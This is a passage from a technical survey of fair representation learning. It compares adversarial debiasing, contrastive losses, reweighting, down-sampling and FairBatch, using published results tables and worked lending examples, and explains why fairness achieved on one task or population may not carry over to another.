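Earlier adversarial methods used cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, averaged over everyone. Madras and colleagues show how this can fail with a representation of a single bit. Suppose 95% of people are in group A, and the bit is 1 for about 3% of group A and 40% of group B. Most people whose bit is 1 still belong to group A, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy guesses A for everyone. Its success, measured as the difference between the groups in how often it guesses B, is 0. An adversary that guesses B whenever the bit is 1 has a success of 0.37. The example slightly overstates the problem with cross-entropy, because the adversary's probabilities still differ with the bit even though its guesses do not.

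The adversary's inputs affect which fairness criterion the training targets. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) observes that most adversarial work on text is motivated by equality of opportunity but doesn't give the adversary the true task label, and so targets demographic parity instead. Giving the adversary that label improved the balance between accuracy and fairness on both of the paper's datasets.

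In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured the harm the choice can do. They used an alternative to adversarial training, described below, because most well-known methods failed to remove group information accurately. They made the representation similar across groups, either overall or among people with the same label, on a version of UCI Adult with half of the positive cases removed from the group with the lower base rate.

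| Representation | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Similar across groups overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Similar within each label | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Training a model to hide group membership completely made equalized odds worse than training without an adversary. When base rates differ, an accurate representation has to contain some information about the group. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified. An adversary that guesses A for qualified people and B for everyone else correctly identifies 40% of A and 80% of B. Those rates add up to 1.2, which is 0.2 more than random guessing would achieve. Reducing this advantage to zero forces the model to make errors, and the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 0.2.

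### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

The case for LAFTR rests on a bound. For any head $c$ on the representation, the demographic parity gap cannot exceed the success of the best possible adversary:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{DP}(c)\;\le\;\max_{a}\,S_{DP}(a)$$

The proof uses the head as an adversary. Suppose a head selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. An adversary that guesses A for everyone selected and B for everyone rejected is right about 50% of A and 70% of B. Its success is $0.5+0.7-1=0.2$, which equals the head's gap. The best adversary does at least as well, so its success is at least 0.2. The argument holds whatever the head predicts, so it covers heads for labels the developer never thought of, including heads built to discriminate, provided they use only the representation.

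The bound assumes that the head and the adversary are applied to the same population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that nobody can guarantee a representation's fairness without access to the distribution of the data it will be used on, and notes that this distribution may differ between universities or from one academic year to the next. The corresponding bound for equalized odds applies even more narrowly because the adversary has to receive the true label, so a bound obtained with the label "will repay" does not cover a head that predicts who will move house.

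The other assumption is that the maximum is taken over all adversaries. Training uses one adversary, with a fixed size and imperfect weights, so its success is a lower bound on what the best one could achieve. A low score may mean that the encoder has hidden the group, or that this adversary cannot find it. Zhang and colleagues prove that their output-only method meets the chosen criterion under certain conditions, including that the adversary is optimal and that the predictor completely fools it. Their convergence proof also needs a loss with a convenient shape, which they acknowledge most neural networks don't have.

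### Fresh probes

One way to check whether adversarial training has removed group information is to freeze the encoder after training and fit a new classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the group. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg did this with encoders trained on tweets to predict either whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji or whether it had mentioned another user. The groups were race (inferred from dialect), gender and age, all balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. In every case, a probe with the same architecture as the adversary predicted the group more accurately than the adversary had during training, when its accuracy hovered around 50%.

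| Task and group | Probe, ordinary training | Probe, adversarial training | Gap of a head that copies the second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.15 |

On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, a probe recovered race from the emoji encoder with 59.7% accuracy. The last column follows from the bound, since success is twice the accuracy minus 1 when the groups are balanced. An ordinary head would probably have a smaller gap, but the adversary's 50% accuracy had suggested that no head could have any gap.

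Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Training against five adversaries at once lowered a probe's accuracy at predicting group membership from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using a larger adversary made no improvement on that task. When 80% of one group's tweets were positive and 80% of the other's were negative, the probe's accuracy was 60.6% after training against the standard adversary and 69.4% after training against one with a much larger hidden layer.

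A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned how much these probes had really found in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They tested the gender and age probes on text from other sources. The gender probe was right 53.7% of the time on held-out tweets from the original collection, but between 48% and 53% on five other datasets. The age probe fell to about 50% on reviews and social media posts, though it reached 55.1% on blogs. Probes of encoders trained without an adversary also mostly dropped to near chance, so adversarial training doesn't explain the drop. The probes seem to have learned patterns specific to the original collection of tweets.

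They did not retest race, where the original recovery was strongest. Even if a probe fails on new text, someone with group labels for that text might be able to train a better one. The bound concerns the best adversary on the target population, so the relevant test is to train a new probe on some people from that population and check it on others.

Adversarial training did worse on tabular data. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) attacked three adversarial methods on UCI Adult. Against LAFTR, an adversary of the size used in training recovered sex with 72.1% accuracy, and a larger one with 84.6%. Against MaxEnt-ARL, the training adversary reached only 50.0%, but simple preprocessing of the representation raised this to 85.2%.

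Adversarial training may fail to remove group information because of how networks are built. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) argues that two common design choices, deterministic representations and injective activation functions, make it hard for a network to delete information. An injective function never maps two different inputs to the same output, so in principle it can be reversed. Training can then scramble the group information enough that one adversary fails to predict group membership, while another adversary still can. Adding randomness to the representation or rounding it heavily does destroy information.

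Balunović and colleagues instead train a separate invertible encoder for each group, called a *normalizing flow*, so that the same representation could have come from a person in either group. Because the encoders are invertible, it is possible to calculate how likely each representation is in each group, and therefore how accurately the best adversary could predict group membership. On UCI Adult, the calculated limit was 61.1% and the strongest probe reached 59.6%, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than two points. Parikh and colleagues used this method for the comparison above. The limit holds for an estimate of the source data's distribution, and it still permits a demographic parity gap of 0.22. Using the encoders also requires each new person's group label.

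Recent results depend heavily on the type of probe. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* used gradient reversal in a large pre-trained model for tables and brought a linear probe's AUC down to 0.542, where 0.5 is guessing. That is good evidence about linear heads, but the team also fitted random forests and boosted trees to the representations, and these can use patterns that a linear probe would miss. *FairSplit* (2026) divides a representation into a part meant to be fair and a part meant to carry the sensitive attribute. On frozen features from CLIP, an image encoder, linear probes had 50–64% balanced accuracy on the fair part, but a small neural network recovered the attribute from it in every setting tested.

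*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) includes a statistical test of fairness in its method, using a separate adversary trained on each candidate encoder's representations. The adversary is trained to make predictions that covary as much as possible with group membership, because for yes-or-no predictions and two groups, the demographic parity gap equals that covariance divided by the variance of the group label. The quality of the test depends on how closely this adversary approximates the best possible one.

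Parikh and colleagues stress that a successful probe doesn't show that a model is unfair. Features that predict an illness can also reveal sex if the illness is more common in one sex. To test for equalized odds, the probe should therefore compare people with the same true label.

### Signs of unstable training

The encoder and the adversary keep changing the problem the other has to solve, so training may never settle. Balunović and colleagues built a small example in which one group's data mirror the other's. Flipping the signs of one group's data would hide membership completely and leave the label easy to predict. In 100 runs from different random starting points, adversarial training rarely found a representation that hid the group.

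The clearest sign that adversarial training has failed is main-task accuracy that stays at chance. In Elazar and Goldberg's emoji task, this happened with a penalty weight of 5. With five adversaries, accuracy stayed at chance for five passes through the data and began to rise only in the sixth, and with ten the task could not be learned. An adversary with 50% accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may have hidden group membership from it or it may have stopped learning, and only a newly trained probe can distinguish the two. Adversary accuracy well below 50% is also a bad sign, because reversing the predictions would make most of them correct.

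Zhang and colleagues found that models trained for equalized odds often ended up closer to demographic parity instead. Starting with a small penalty weight and raising it in proportion to the square root of the step count, while shrinking the predictor's step size, helped. They still called the method "often touchy" because poor settings made it diverge quickly.

A single run is weak evidence of how well a setting works. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) repeated each configuration five times and found that accuracy varied widely among adversarially trained models with similar levels of fairness. Adversarial debiasing was also the exception in Han and colleagues' benchmark, where a larger penalty weight did not reliably shrink its gap. Madras and colleagues dealt with the variation by saving the encoder every 50 passes through the data, training seven new classifiers on each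 saved version, and keeping the version with the lowest median sum of error and gap on validation data. This is straightforward but slow for the source label. A developer who doesn't yet know the target label can run the probes but can't use this method to choose a version for the target task.

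## Contrastive losses and balanced training

Much of the instability of adversarial training comes from the second network, the adversary. A contrastive loss also shapes the representation, but it compares people's representations with each other, so it needs no adversary. Balanced training is simpler still and only changes the weight of each case. The source label matters in both methods because it determines which pairs a contrastive loss compares and which weights balanced training applies.

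### How a contrastive loss works

Contrastive learning uses each case in a batch in turn as the *anchor*. Training makes the anchor's representation more similar to those of some other cases and less similar to those of the rest. Researchers call these positives and negatives, but *matches* and *non-matches* are harder to confuse with positive and negative labels. Without labels, the match for a photograph is another crop of it. In *supervised contrastive learning*, or SupCon, every other case with the anchor's label is a match.

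Let $r_i$ be the representation of case $i$, scaled to length 1, so that $r_i\cdot r_j$ measures how similar two cases are. With $M(i)$ as the set of matches for anchor $i$, the loss is:

$$L_{con}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|M(i)|}\sum_{m\in M(i)}\ln\frac{\exp(r_i\cdot r_m/\tau)}{\sum_{q\neq i}\exp(r_i\cdot r_q/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose an anchor has one match with similarity 0.8 and one non-match with similarity 0.6. At $\tau = 0.1$, its loss is 0.13. If the non-match's similarity also reaches 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69.

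Used alone, SupCon can make a model less fair. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. First, if most people with one label are women and most people with the other are men, storing sex in the representation lowers the loss, because it brings most matches closer together and moves most non-matches apart. The proof of this covers an idealised dataset with a strong imbalance (more than four to one when there are two labels) and relies on several approximations. Second, large groups supply more anchors and more matches, so their representations form tighter clusters. In the paper's experiments on CelebA photographs, models trained with SupCon had a larger equalized odds gap than models trained with an ordinary classification loss in five of the six pairings of one label with one group attribute.

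### Choosing pairs for fairness

Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, add two contrastive terms to the ordinary prediction loss $L$:

$$\alpha L+\beta\,(L_{label}-L_{group})$$

The matches are cases with the same task label in $L_{label}$ and cases from the same group in $L_{group}$. The minus sign before $L_{group}$ reverses its effect, so training spreads members of a group apart and mixes them with the other group.

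Park and colleagues use one term, the fair supervised contrastive loss (FSCL). The matches are still cases with the anchor's label, but the denominator contains only the set $N(i)$ of cases with a different label and the same group:

$$L_{FSCL}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|M(i)|}\sum_{m\in M(i)}\ln\frac{\exp(r_i\cdot r_m/\tau)}{\sum_{q\in N(i)}\exp(r_i\cdot r_q/\tau)}$$

Drawing non-matches only from the anchor's own group removes the incentive to store group membership. When the match also comes from that group, the whole comparison is within one group, so group information cannot help to separate the match from the non-matches. When the match comes from the other group, storing group membership moves the match away from the anchor and brings the non-matches closer, which raises the loss.

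| Pair | $L_{label}$ | $-L_{group}$ | FSCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label, same group | Pull | Push | Pull |
| Same label, different group | Pull | Pull | Pull |
| Different label, same group | Push | Push | Push |
| Different label, different group | Push | Pull | Not compared |

Only the $-L_{group}$ column is independent of the task label. If a man and a woman both repaid a loan but only one of them moved house within the year, FSCL pulls their representations together when the label is repayment and never compares them when the label is moving house. If both were women, FSCL would pull them together under the first label and push them apart under the second. When two labels are unrelated and each splits the population in half, half of all pairs change roles in this way.

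### What the two losses achieved

In their 2021 experiments, Shen and colleagues kept a pre-trained text or image network fixed and trained two layers on top of it. The gap in the table is the root mean square, over all labels, of the difference in true positive rates between groups, in percentage points.

| Label | Groups | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, contrastive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
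| Happy or sad tweet | Dialect | 40.2 | 13.9 | 72.1% → 75.8% |
| Hate speech or not | Age | 18.0 | 13.5 | 85.0% → 83.6% |
| 12 activities in photographs | Gender | 11.8 | 10.4 | 59.0% → 57.1% |
| 28 occupations in biographies | Gender | 16.7 | 16.8 | 82.2% → 81.7% |
| Nurse or surgeon only | Gender | 16.7 | 4.9 | 96.6% → 94.6% |

The method did little when there were many labels. Shen and colleagues suspected that 28 clusters were too hard to keep apart. When they tested this by training on nurses and surgeons alone, the gap fell by more than two thirds. A developer who validated the loss on a yes-or-no label could therefore badly misjudge how it would perform on one with many categories.

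Hiding the group was also not the same as closing the gap. On the 28 occupations, a linear probe's accuracy at recovering gender fell from 99.2% to 75.2%, but the gap didn't change. For nurses and surgeons, the gap became small even though the probe still recovered gender 85.6% of the time.

Training on the tweets took 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 6.5 times for a model with three adversaries. A variant that trained the two layers with the contrastive terms alone and fitted a classifier afterwards was even faster. It reduced the gap on the 28 occupations to 7.4 points, but accuracy fell sharply to 56.6%.

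Park and colleagues trained a whole image encoder with FSCL, froze it, and then trained a classifier on its output to predict the same label. Their improved version, FSCL+, also gives every combination of label and group equal total weight among the anchors, and each group equal weight among an anchor's matches. The table shows the average of the true positive and false positive rate gaps on CelebA, in percentage points.

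| Label | Groups | SupCon | FSCL | FSCL+ | Accuracy, SupCon → FSCL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Sex | 30.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 80.5% → 79.1% |
| Attractive | Age | 21.7 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 80.1% → 79.1% |
| Big nose | Sex | 20.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 84.6% → 82.9% |
| Big nose | Age | 16.9 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 84.4% → 84.1% |
| Bags under eyes | Sex | 20.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 84.3% → 83.4% |
| Bags under eyes | Age | 10.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 84.0% → 83.5% |

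Most of the improvement comes from the choice of pairs, and the extra weighting adds less. For attractiveness and sex, adding an adversary to SupCon reduced the gap only to 21.0 points and lowered accuracy by almost four points. Adding one to FSCL+ increased the gap from 6.5 to 9.0 points. Each row has its own source label or group attribute, so the table doesn't show what happens when one encoder is reused for another label.

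Park and colleagues also trained a version of the encoder without task labels, matching each photograph only with another crop of itself. Compared with contrastive training without a fairness rule, this version reduced the gap between men and women from 29.4 to 14.8 points for attractiveness and from 16.4 to 6.1 for big nose, and accuracy fell by about one point in each case. So the encoder doesn't need task labels to become fairer, but the version with labels left a gap less than half as large for attractiveness.

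The number of group labels was easier to reduce. When only 5% of the photographs had a recorded sex, the team trained a classifier on those and used its predictions for the rest. The gap for attractiveness was then 18.8 points, still smaller than the gap for SupCon with an adversary and every group label. With half of the group labels, the gap was 12.8 points.

Later work has applied contrastive losses more widely. *FairContrast* (2025) adapts them to tabular data, and *SHaSaM* (2026) returns to facial attributes, selecting hard samples for training.

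### FairNet: a correction that switches on for some people

*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) applies a contrastive correction to an already trained model. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W+UV$. For a 768 by 768 matrix, thin matrices of rank 8 add about 12,000 parameters to the original 590,000.

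A small detector reads the model's internal representation and estimates whether the case belongs to the minority group. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the model uses $W+UV$, and otherwise it uses $W$. Training adjusts $U$ and $V$ with a *triplet loss*:

$$\max\big(0,\;D(r_a,r_m)-D(r_a,r_n)+c\big)$$

The anchor $a$ belongs to the minority group, the match $m$ has the same task label but belongs to the majority, $n$ is a non-match, and $D$ is a distance. The loss is zero when the non-match is farther from the anchor than the match is by at least the margin $c$. The task label again determines who can be a match, so a correction trained for one label aligns the wrong people for another.

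| Group labels available | Equalized odds gap, CelebA | Equalized odds gap, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| None | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Some of the training data | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| All, including at test time | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but these two tests concern spurious associations more than unfairness to people. On CelebA, the label was male and the "group" was blond hair. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the "group" was whether a pair contained a negation. The best results also depend on knowing each case's group at test time.

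In the setting with some group labels, removing the detector and applying the correction to everyone reduced CelebA accuracy from 95.9% to 94.1% and narrowed the gap slightly to 5.3 points. Replacing the triplet loss with an ordinary classification loss left a gap of 8.5 points. The contrastive loss therefore accounts for 2.9 points of the full method's 5.0-point improvement over ordinary training.

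Zhou and colleagues derive the condition under which the correction doesn't lower overall accuracy. If the minority is 10% of the population, and the correction would raise its accuracy by three points but lower the majority's by one, the detector has to switch on at least three times as often for members of the minority as for members of the majority. If the minority is only 5% of a new population, the ratio has to be more than six, so a detector that was good enough on the source population may not be good enough on the target.

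Their test on HateXplain, a collection of posts for detecting hate speech, does involve demographic groups. In BERT, a language model, a correction for African American people reduced the equalized odds gap by race from 20.1 to 11.2 points but barely changed the gap by gender, from 12.9 to 12.6. Adding a separate correction for women reduced the gender gap to 8.2 and the race gap to 9.8. In a smaller version of BERT, the correction for women also reduced the equalized odds gap by gender, but the demographic parity gap rose from 7.6 to 12.9 points. Correcting for one attribute or criterion therefore doesn't remove the need to test the others.

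### Balanced training and a worked example

Like FSCL+, balanced training aims to stop the larger group from dominating the loss. Developers can do this with any model by *reweighting*, which multiplies each case's loss by a weight, or by *resampling*, which changes how often each case appears in training.

Suppose 100 people in a dataset repaid a loan, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. Ordinary training counts the repayers in A four times as heavily as those in B, so it mainly learns what a reliable borrower in A looks like. To balance them, the developer can weight each person by the number of people with that label, $n_y$, divided by the number who also belong to the same group, $n_{y,g}$:

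$$w_{y,g}=\frac{n_y}{n_{y,g}}$$

The weights are 100/80 = 1.25 for A and 100/20 = 5 for B, so each group's repayers have a total weight of 100.

The developer then reuses the dataset to predict who will move house within a year, which is true of 40 people in A and 60 in B. The weights should now be 100/40 = 2.5 and 100/60 = 1.67. If the developer keeps the old ones, the movers in A have a total weight of 40 × 1.25 = 50 and those in B have 60 × 5 = 300. The old weights therefore make the imbalance worse, because group B counts six times as heavily as group A, compared with 1.5 times without any weights.

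*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) divides such weights by the number of groups, which gives 0.625 and 2.5 for the repayers. The ratio is the same, but the total weight stays at 100 instead of doubling. This matters if the developer weights only the people with the positive label, because the undivided weights would also make repayers count twice as much relative to everyone else.

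### Conditional and joint balance

Several kinds of balance are possible. Suppose the example also includes 400 people who did not repay, 240 from group A and 160 from group B. The table shows the total weight of each combination of label and group under the schemes that Han, Baldwin and Cohn compare, with the overall total fixed at 500.

| Scheme | Repaid, A | Repaid, B | Did not repay, A | Did not repay, B |
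|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 80 | 20 | 240 | 160 |
| Groups balanced overall | 62.5 | 27.8 | 187.5 | 222.2 |
| Conditional balance | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Equality of opportunity | 50 | 50 | 240 | 160 |
| Joint balance | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |

Giving the two groups equal total weight still leaves A's repayers with more than twice the weight of B's. *Conditional balance* gives the groups equal weight within each label and keeps each label's share of the total unchanged. The scheme for equality of opportunity balances the groups only within the positive label. *Joint balance* gives every combination of group and label equal weight, so repayers rise from a fifth of the total weight to half. The model will then tend to predict repayment too often unless the developer adjusts the threshold.

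The difference was large on the biographies, where some of the 28 occupations are rare. Each occupation counts as the positive label in turn, so the equality of opportunity scheme matches conditional balance. Han, Baldwin and Cohn tested each scheme by reweighting and by *down-sampling*, which discards cases from the larger combinations.

| Scheme | Method | Training cases | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
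| No balancing | None | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Groups balanced overall | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Conditional balance | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Conditional balance | Down-sampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Joint balance | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Joint balance | Down-sampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Down-sampling to joint balance shrinks all 56 combinations of occupation and gender to the size of the smallest, which leaves about 90 people in each. Down-sampling to conditional balance offered the best compromise, even though it discarded 86% of the data. Reweighting towards conditional balance did worse on both measures. A developer therefore has to test the method (down-sampling or reweighting) as well as the type of balance (joint or conditional).

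Equal weights also do not guarantee equal error rates, because one group's cases may be harder to classify. On the happy and sad tweets, where the training data linked sentiment to dialect, reweighting reduced the gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points. Han, Baldwin and Cohn then gave the combinations that were too common in the data 40% of the weight within each label instead of 50%, and the gap fell to 11.3 points. Accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than with equal weights.

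Balancing matters even more if the model receives the group label as an input. The same team built a network with a shared encoder and a separate encoder for each group. Without balanced training, its gap on the tweets was 65.2 points, about twice that of the ordinary model, because it relied on group membership to predict the answer. Reweighting reduced the gap to 13.8 points. This design needs every person's group label at prediction time as well as during training.

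### FairBatch: adjusting the balance during training

A fixed weight reflects how many people there are, whereas the aim is equal performance. FairBatch, by Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, adjusts the sampling according to how well the model is doing. For equality of opportunity, let $s$ be the share of each batch that comes from group A's positive cases. The positive cases as a whole keep their normal share, so whatever A loses goes to B. After each pass through the data, the rule is:

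$$s\leftarrow s+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(L^{1,A}-L^{1,B}\big)$$

$L^{1,A}$ and $L^{1,B}$ are the model's average losses on the positive cases in groups A and B, and $\alpha$ is the step size. In the loan example, repayers make up 20% of each batch, with 16% from group A and 4% from group B. If the model does worse on B's repayers and the step is half a percentage point, the next shares are 15.5% and 4.5%. The shares continue to shift until the losses are equal, and may move past an even split of 10% each if B's repayers are harder to recognise.

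Equalized odds needs a second share for the negative cases, and FairBatch adjusts whichever share has the larger difference in loss. For demographic parity, FairBatch changes the mix of positive and negative labels within each group, so it needs the true labels even though the criterion does not use them. Roh and colleagues prove that the rule comes within one step of the best share when there is only one share to adjust and the losses meet certain mathematical conditions, but neural networks generally have no such guarantee.

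They tested it with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on men and women in the COMPAS and UCI Adult data. They measured the largest difference between a group's true positive rate and the overall true positive rate. This difference is smaller than the gap between the two groups' rates.

| Method | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| Fixed reweighting | 0.137 | 0.134 |
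| FairBatch | 0.022 | 0.011 |

FairBatch lost at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Fixed reweighting more than doubled the disparity on Adult, although it reduced the demographic parity measure there from 0.125 to 0.052. A likely explanation is that the weights made high incomes equally common among men and women in training. That encourages similar selection rates but can raise women's true positive rate above men's.

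### The methods side by side

Shen and colleagues' 2021 and 2022 papers report identical results for ordinary training on the tweets and the biographies, so their other figures are reasonably comparable. Comparisons between teams need more caution, because Han, Baldwin and Cohn started from a gap of 31.0 points on the same tweets, compared with 40.2 in those two papers.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
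|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1% | 40.2 | 82.2% | 16.7 |
| Three adversaries | 74.5% | 30.6 | 79.7% | 16.8 |
| Contrastive loss | 75.8% | 13.9 | 81.7% | 16.8 |
| Down-sampling, conditional | 76.2% | 15.0 | 78.5% | 9.2 |
| Reweighting, joint | 76.2% | 14.7 | 76.2% | 8.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.8% | 15.4 | 81.8% | 10.8 |

Every method improved accuracy on the tweets, whose test data had no link between dialect and sentiment. The biographies had the same imbalance in the training and test data, and every method lowered accuracy on them. FairBatch had the best trade-off, narrowing the gap by 5.9 points while lowering accuracy by 0.4 points.

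However, FairBatch could not learn a usable model from 1,000 or fewer training tweets, whereas the loss-difference penalty still worked. The same happened on small samples of the biographies when Shen and colleagues kept only the eight most common occupations.

Balanced training also combines well with other methods. Han, Baldwin and Cohn added down-sampling to a model with three adversaries, and the gap on the tweets fell from 18.5 to 14.3 points, though accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 72.2%.

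### Labels and tuning

| Method | Group labels | Task labels | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss with two terms | All training cases | All training cases | Weights of the terms, temperature |
| FSCL+ | All, or a small share plus guesses | All, or none in the weaker version | Temperature |
| FairNet | All, some or none; best results also need them at test time | All training cases | Detector threshold, margin, weights of the terms |
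| Reweighting and down-sampling | All training cases | All training cases | Choice of scheme |
| FairBatch | All training cases | All training cases | Step size |

Reweighting and down-sampling are the easiest to set up, but in their standard form they have no setting that trades accuracy against fairness. A developer who finds the accuracy loss too large has to switch schemes or aim for a different balance. FairBatch allows some control through its step size, which Roh and colleagues chose by cross-validation from values between 0.0001 and 0.05.

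When a developer trains a model on the same people for a new task, they can reuse the group labels but have to recalculate the weights or choose the pairs again. That requires the new task labels, at least for the training cases. Only the version of FSCL that doesn't use task labels can start training before those labels exist.

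## Why a constraint met on one task can fail on another

A fairness penalty makes the scores from one output head similar across the groups of one population. Reusing the model can change the head, the population or the label, and each change can open a gap between groups for a different reason.

### A feature the penalty leaves behind

A lender has two equally large groups of applicants and two yes-or-no features. The feature $u$ is 1 for applicants with a steady job, who make up half of each group. The feature $v$ is 1 for homeowners, who make up 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Within each group, the two features are independent. The source label is repayment, with this probability:

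$$P(Y=1\mid u,v)=0.1+0.5u+0.3v$$

An accurate model trained without a penalty uses this probability as its score. The average score is 0.56 in group A and 0.44 in group B, and the difference of 0.12 comes entirely from $v$. If the lender approves everyone with a score above 0.7, only homeowners with a steady job get a loan. They make up 35% of group A and 15% of group B, so the demographic parity gap is 0.20.

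Suppose the encoder passes on $u$ and $v$ unchanged, and the head computes $w_0+w_u u+w_v v$. The groups differ only in $v$, by 0.4, so the difference in mean scores is $0.4\,|w_v|$. If the developer adds this difference to a squared-error loss with penalty weight $\lambda$, the best weight on $v$ is:

$$w_v=\max(0,\;0.3-0.8\lambda)$$

A penalty weight of 0.375 or more sets it to exactly zero. The score becomes $0.25+0.5u$, the lender approves everyone with a steady job, and the gap falls to 0.

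The representation still contains $v$. Once the head gives $v$ a weight of zero, changing how the encoder stores $v$ no longer affects any score, so the penalty has no gradient that would make the encoder drop it.

A second team freezes the encoder and trains a new head to predict who will buy home insurance. Suppose all homeowners buy it and nobody else does, so the target label equals $v$. The new head puts all its weight on $v$ and makes no mistakes. It selects 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a demographic parity gap of 0.40. An encoder trained without the penalty would have supplied the same two features and led to the same gap, so no fairness carried over. The equality of opportunity gap is 0, because the head finds every buyer in both groups. Whether the demographic parity gap is a problem depends on which criterion suits home insurance.

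Deleting $v$ from the representation would close the parity gap, but accuracy would drop from 100% to 50% because $u$ is unrelated to the new label. The encoder could instead flip $v$ at random for a quarter of the applicants, which gives an accuracy of 75% and a gap of 0.20. When base rates differ, equal selection rates make some loss of accuracy unavoidable. Here, the two groups' error rates would have to add up to at least 0.4, so accuracy could not exceed 80%. Reaching 80% would require knowing each applicant's group.

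The effect of deleting a feature also depends on which other features remain. *Impossibility results for fair representations* gives an example with two features that each equal 1 for half of each group, regardless of the true label. Neither feature alone gives any information about group membership. But the two features are equal for every member of one group and differ for every member of the other, so a head that uses both can separate the groups perfectly.

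### The old classifier on new people and new labels

The lender's own classifier, which approves everyone with a steady job, can become unfair without any new training. Suppose the lender uses it in a region where 60% of group A and 40% of group B have steady jobs, which makes the demographic parity gap 0.20. The unpenalised classifier also requires home ownership. If ownership rates stayed the same and the two features remained independent, it would approve 42% of group A and 12% of group B, a gap of 0.30. Fairness therefore carried over in part in this case.

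Suppose the population stays the same and only the label changes. A college uses the classifier to predict who would complete a course. Out of 100 people in each group, 40 would complete it, and the classifier selects 32 of those 40 in group A and 16 in group B. It still selects 50 people from each group, so demographic parity holds. But the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.40, so the equality of opportunity gap is 0.40.

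| Use | What changed | Demographic parity gap | Equality of opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised classifier, repayment | Nothing | 0 | 0.06 |
| New head, home insurance | Label and head | 0.40 | 0 |
| Old classifier, new region | Population | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Old classifier, course completion | Label | 0 | 0.40 |

The classifier already had a small equality of opportunity gap on repayment, because a demographic parity penalty doesn't control that criterion. The figure of 0.09 is based on the assumption that the repayment formula and home ownership are the same in the new region.

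### What no representation can guarantee

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that such failures are not specific to one method. Under the paper's strict standard, a representation guarantees fairness only if every classifier that could be built on it is fair, including classifiers built by users who want to discriminate.

For demographic parity, the paper shows that any classifier that doesn't treat everyone identically is unfair on some population. Such a classifier must give one answer to somebody in group A and the opposite answer to somebody in group B. For instance, if it selects everyone in A, it must reject somebody in B, because otherwise it would treat everyone the same. In a population where everyone in A resembles the first person and everyone in B resembles the second, the classifier selects all of one group and none of the other, so the gap in selection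 rates is 1. In the lending example, this would be a region where everyone in group A has a steady job and nobody in group B does.

If a representation distinguishes between at least two people, some classifier that uses it can violate demographic parity on some population. Only a representation that makes everyone look the same can guarantee demographic parity for every population, and it would be useless for prediction. But the proof uses the worst possible population, so it doesn't show how large the gap will be on an ordinary one.

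A change of population can also break equalized odds, even if the rule that determines the true label stays the same. A classifier may select some kinds of qualified people and reject others. If a population's qualified members of group A are all of the kinds the classifier selects, and those of group B are all of the kinds it rejects, the true positive rate is 1 for A and 0 for B.

If two labels differ and at least one has unequal base rates across groups, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both and also guarantee equalized odds on both. This is true even when the population never changes.

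To see why, call the labels $f$ and $g$. A representation that allows perfect accuracy on both lets a user build a classifier that outputs $f$ and another that outputs $g$. The guarantee requires each to satisfy equalized odds when the other is the true label. Let $p_{10}$ be the share of a group with $f=1$ and $g=0$, and define the other three shares in the same way. With $g$ as the true label, the true and false positive rates of $f$ are:

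$$\frac{p_{11}}{p_{11}+p_{01}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{p_{10}}{p_{10}+p_{00}}$$

With the roles reversed, the rates of $g$ are:

$$\frac{p_{11}}{p_{11}+p_{10}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{p_{01}}{p_{01}+p_{00}}$$

If all four rates are the same in both groups, then the ratios between the shares are the same, and therefore so are the shares. Each label must then have the same base rate in both groups, which contradicts the starting assumption.

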